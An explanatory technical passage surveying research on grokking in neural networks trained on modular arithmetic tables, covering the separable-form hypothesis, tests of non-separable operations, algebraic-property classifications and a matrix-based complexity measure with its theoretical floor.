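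Besides frozen embeddings, they reused the frozen middle of a trained network. A middle trained on either addition or multiplication allowed a new network to learn both 2a + b and ab + b from 30% of the table, less than a network trained from scratch needs for either task. Embeddings from addition, however, prevented the network from learning ab + b at any training fraction, and those from multiplication did the same for 2a + b. These results would be expected if the middle adds angles and the embedding determines which cycle the angles belong to.

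For a³ + ab² + b, the Fourier analysis showed no clear pattern, and no frozen part of a network trained on addition, subtraction or multiplication led to generalization, even with 90% of the table. Neither result explains why networks fail on this task. A network that hasn't generalized contains no general algorithm to find, so the missing pattern is a consequence of the failure. When Furuta and colleagues reused the middle of a network trained on subtraction for subtraction itself, it didn't work, so the transfer test also gives false negatives.

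The known algorithms explain why networks can complete some tables. Once each symbol has the right angle or matrix, the same calculation fills in every cell, including those left out of training. No such calculation is known for x³ + xy² + y, but that alone doesn't mean networks can't generalize on it. Power et al.'s networks generalized on the rule that divides for odd y and subtracts for even y, which doesn't fit on a single cycle either.

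## Rules proposed for which operations generalize

The angle method works when a network can look up an angle for each symbol, add the two angles and look up the answer. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* turns this into a general prediction. Suppose a two-layer network trains on part of the table for a polynomial modulo a prime p, with a common optimizer, loss and type of regularization. The paper's hypothesis is that the network gets the whole test set right if the polynomial has the separable form

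h(g₁(x) + g₂(y)) mod p,

where g₁, g₂ and h are functions from the remainders modulo p to themselves. For (4x + y²)³, for example, g₁ multiplies by 4, g₂ squares and h cubes. A stronger version of the hypothesis extends this to transformers and other standard networks.

### Tests of the separable form

The paper tested the hypothesis on three separable polynomials, each paired with a version that has one extra term. The networks were MLPs with 5,000 hidden units, trained on half the table. They reached 100% training accuracy every time, with these test accuracies:

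| Polynomial | Modulo 97 | Modulo 23 |
|---|---|---|
| (4x + y²)³ | 100% | 100% |
| (4x + y²)³ + xy | 2.27% | 1.89% |
| (2x + 3y)⁴ | 100% | 100% |
| (2x + 3y)⁴ − x² | 3.93% | 7.17% |
| (5x³ + 2y⁴)² | 100% | 100% |
| (5x³ + 2y⁴)² − y | 72.32% | 2.64% |

Identical rows can account for the 72%, even if the network has not partly learned the rule. Modulo 97, the numbers x, 35x and 61x have the same cube, so their rows in the last table are the same. A network that has learned that these rows match can copy a missing answer from either of the other two. With half the table in the training set, at least one of the two copies is available with probability 1 − 0.5² = 75%. Modulo 23, every number has only one cube root, so no two rows are the same and the network cannot copy answers this way. This explanation is an inference from the arithmetic, but it fits both results.

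The thresholds that Furuta and colleagues measured on a transformer also agree with the hypothesis. Of their 35 operations, 31 are separable, counting multiplication and its renamed versions, and all 31 generalized from 70% of the table or less. The other four needed at least 80% or never generalized.

The hypothesis should also specify the amount of data, since nine of those 31 separable operations failed to generalize at a training fraction of 0.3.

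The rule also allows functions h that discard too much. For example, 1 − (x − y)⁹⁶ modulo 97 is separable. It equals 1 when x = y and 0 otherwise, because the 96th power of every nonzero number is 1. In an MLP with separate input weights for the two operands, only the training data can link row 5 to column 5. If half the cells are in training, about half of the 1s are missing, and the training cells don't determine where they belong. A network could score about 99% by always answering 0, but it would have no basis for identifying the missing 1s.

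### Can networks learn operations that are not separable?

Both versions of the hypothesis present the form as a sufficient condition for learnability. The paper also treats it as a necessary condition when it uses the form to sort polynomials into learnable and non-learnable ones. Power et al.'s operations can be used to test this.

The test is meaningful only if the sum inside h is taken modulo p. If the sum could be any whole number, 97x + y would be different in every cell, so h could be a lookup table of the answers and every operation would be separable. Multiplication needs a small exception because it fits the form only if zero is excluded and exponents are added modulo p − 1.

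The operation x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, which no network has learned, is not separable, as the converse would predict. In row x = 0 the answer is y, so all 97 answers are different. If the operation were separable, g₂ would have to give a different value for every y, because two equal values would produce two equal answers in that row. Then g₂(y) would run through all 97 remainders, as would g₁(x) + g₂(y) in every row, so every row would contain the same 97 answers in some order. But row x = 1 is 1 + y² + y, which equals 1 at both y = 0 and y = 96.

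The same check rules out x² + xy + y². No two of its columns are identical, so g₂ would again have to take every value, and each answer would have to occur the same number of times in every row. Completing the square gives (y + x/2)² + 3x²/4, so row x contains 3x²/4 exactly once and every other answer twice or not at all. The answer that occurs once is 0 in row 0 but 25 in row 1, so the counts differ between rows.

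The rule that divides for odd y and subtracts for even y fails for a different reason. The hypothesis covers this rule, because any table modulo a prime can be written as a polynomial. Column 0 is x − 0, which takes all 97 values, so h would have to be one-to-one. Two columns that agree in one cell would then have the same g₂(y) and agree everywhere. But column 0 and column 3, which is x/3, agree at x = 0 and differ at x = 1.

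Power et al.'s transformer generalized on both of these operations, so the converse is false when enough of the table is available. The weaker claim that non-separable polynomials need much more data is still plausible, but the evidence for it comes from only a handful of polynomials.

### Factorizable polynomials

Furuta and colleagues propose a less exact criterion. They call a polynomial factorizable if it is a power of a + b or a − b, possibly with lower powers of the same expression added, as in (a + b)² + a + b. They found that networks grok such polynomials easily, even though these contain cross terms like ab when multiplied out, but do not easily grok a² + ab + b².

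The name is misleading, because a² + ab + b² does factor modulo 97. It equals (a − 35b)(a − 61b), since 35 + 61 = −1 and 35 · 61 = 1. The easy polynomials all depend on a and b only through a single sum or difference, which makes them a special case of the separable form. That form also covers a² + b² and ab, which networks learn easily but which Furuta and colleagues put in other categories. A network using the factors of a² + ab + b² would have to compute two different combinations of a and b and then multiply them, so one round of adding angles would not be enough.

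Whether a network generalizes on an operation can also depend on what other operations it is learning, which no rule based only on that operation's formula can account for. Furuta and colleagues trained a network on a² + ab + b² together with a² + b² and (a + b)², using 30% of each operation's table, and found that the two easier operations helped it generalize on the harder one. The reason may be that a² + ab + b² is half the sum of the other two. Adding (a + b)³ to training on a³ + ab² + b also raised test accuracy on a³ + ab² + b, but accuracy leveled off below 100%.

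### Is the problem representation or training?

*Grokking Modular Polynomials* also describes a network with hand-set weights that computes non-separable polynomials. For 2x⁴y + x²y² + 3xy³, one small network computes x⁴y by adding exponents, a second computes x²y² and a third computes xy³. A sharp softmax, which pushes the highest score close to 1 and the others close to 0, turns each result into a nearly definite number. A final network uses angles to add the three numbers with the coefficients 2, 1 and 3.

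With 500 hidden units for each product and 2,000 for the sum, this design got every cell right for three polynomials, modulo both 97 and 23. It should also work for x³ + xy² + y, which was not among the three, because x³ and y each depend on only one number and need just a lookup. So a network can represent a general method for these polynomials, and the difficulty is learning it through training. The paper suggests training the parts separately on multiplication and addition and then combining them, but leaves this to future work.

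In one unusual type of network, whether the network can represent an operation does decide the outcome. The network in *Algebraic Representability as the Limiting Regime of Grokking* receives each number as a point on a circle, and each hidden unit raises a weighted sum of the two inputs, a and b, to a fixed power k. However many hidden units it has, its output can combine only k + 1 particular waves. For small non-negative m and n, it can represent ma + nb only when m + n = k. Representability correctly predicted the results of 584 of the 585 runs, though 510 of these were predicted failures. The one exception succeeded with longer training.

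The rule is exact because the network is so restricted. An ordinary MLP memorized all 39 tasks and grokked several that the restricted network could not represent, including ab. When its input values were trainable, the restricted network learned every task except ab. Multiplication needs learned values for the answers as well as the inputs, but this network's answers have fixed positions on the circle.

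### Algebraic properties

Many formulas can produce the same table, so formulas may be the wrong thing to classify. *Grokking Finite-Dimensional Algebra* instead sorts multiplication rules by whether they are associative, are commutative and have an identity element. Each symbol is a pair of remainders modulo 7, so there are 49 symbols and each table has 2,401 cells. Eight coefficients determine a rule, which gives 7⁸ = 5,764,801 possible rules. The experiments used ten rules from each non-empty category, at training fractions from 0.2 to 0.9, with two runs each.

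The networks generalized soonest on rules classed as associative and commutative with no identity element. Associative, noncommutative rules with no identity came next, and the remaining categories were almost indistinguishable. According to the paper, this is because a network has to find matrices that multiply in the same way as the symbols. An identity element adds a condition the matrices must meet, while commutativity makes some conditions redundant.

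The paper's counts cast doubt on the part about identity elements. The identity can be any of the 48 nonzero pairs. Once it is chosen, the square of one other element determines the rule, and that square can take any of 49 values. So 48 · 49 = 2,352 rules have an identity, and all of them are associative and commutative. The paper counts only 996. It lists another 1,741 associative, commutative rules as having no identity, but by this calculation only 385 of those lack one. If the ten sampled rules came from that list, most of them probably had an identity.

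Associativity alone didn't make a rule easy either. The rules correctly classed as having an identity are all associative, but they were about as hard as the non-associative ones.

The paper also found that networks took longer to generalize on rules of higher rank. Rank here is the number of dimensions the answers span. On pairs modulo 7, a rule of rank 1 has at most 7 different answers and a rule of rank 2 has at most 49. This relationship between rank and time to generalize may be the more useful result, although most of the experiments covered only these very small algebras.

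### Algebraic complexity

A yes-or-no property can't explain why one operation needs 30% of its table and another 80%. Huh proposed a numerical measure of complexity based on a model that represents symbols as matrices. For a table with n symbols, the model has an n × n matrix A_a for each first operand, B_b for each second operand and C_c for each answer. The score of answer c is the trace of A_a B_b C_c divided by n, which should be 1 for the right answer and 0 for the others. During training, a penalty discourages solutions in which small changes to the matrices change the scores a lot. An operation's complexity is the smallest penalty with which the model can reproduce the full table exactly.

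Huh trained the model on twelve of Power et al.'s operations. The model completed the tables for x + y, x − y, x/y, x² + y² and the product in S5 from about 18% of the data, and did about as well on x·y·x⁻¹. It needed considerably more data for x·y·x, the mixed rule and the higher-degree polynomials. Overall performance across training fractions fell steadily as complexity rose.

A second version of the model uses the same matrix for a symbol in all three positions. This version needed only about 5% of the table for group operations such as addition, but more for operations such as subtraction. This supports the idea that sharing an embedding between positions can make one table harder to learn than a renamed version of it.

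Huh, Horesh and Jeong (2025), in *Functional Compression as Occam's Razor*, worked out which tables have the lowest possible complexity. The argument is easier to follow with numbers in place of matrices. If u, v and w are numbers with uvw = 1, the penalty for one cell is (uv)² + (vw)² + (wu)². The product of these three terms is 1, so their average is at least 1 and their sum at least 3. The sum is exactly 3 only if u, v and w are each 1 or −1.

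The same bound holds for matrices. Since the table has n² cells, its complexity is at least 3n², or 28,227 for n = 97. The table reaches this bound only if the matrices are unitary (they preserve lengths) and A_a B_b is the inverse of C_c whenever c is the right answer. Multiplying the matrices then carries out the operation. If the table has no repeats in any row or column, the operation then inherits the associativity of matrix multiplication, at least after renaming. Huh and colleagues prove that such a table reaches the bound if and only if it is isotopic to a group. They checked their main theorems with the proof assistant Lean.

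A table with repeats has to meet another condition to reach the floor. If row a has the same answer in columns b and b′, then A_a B_b = A_a B_b′ at the floor. Canceling A_a gives B_b = B_b′, so the two columns must be identical in every row. The table for x² + y² meets this condition, since its columns for y and −y are identical, and it reaches the floor. The table for x³ + xy² + y fails the condition because row x = 1 has the same answer at y = 0 and y = 96, but row x = 0 has different answers there.

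The operations x² + xy + y² and x·y·x⁻¹ in S5 also lie above the floor, so the theorem does not distinguish them from the polynomial that no network has learned, even though Huh's model learned x·y·x⁻¹ from little data. The deciding factor must be how far above the floor an operation lies, but the theorem shows only that the gap is positive. In numerical experiments on tables with five to eight symbols, Huh and colleagues found that the gap tended to grow with the number of ways in which associativity fails.

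The theorem also applies only to complete tables, so it doesn't give the fraction of a table that a network needs to generalize. The score is defined for this model and penalty, not for Power et al.'s transformer, and Huh and colleagues leave MLPs and transformers to future work.

Existing evidence suggests that the score would miss some of what makes an operation hard for a transformer. Renaming does not change the score, so x² + xy + y² and x² + xy + y² + x have the same complexity, although Furuta and colleagues' transformer learned only the first. The separable form also ignores how the rows and columns are labeled, so it has the same limitation.
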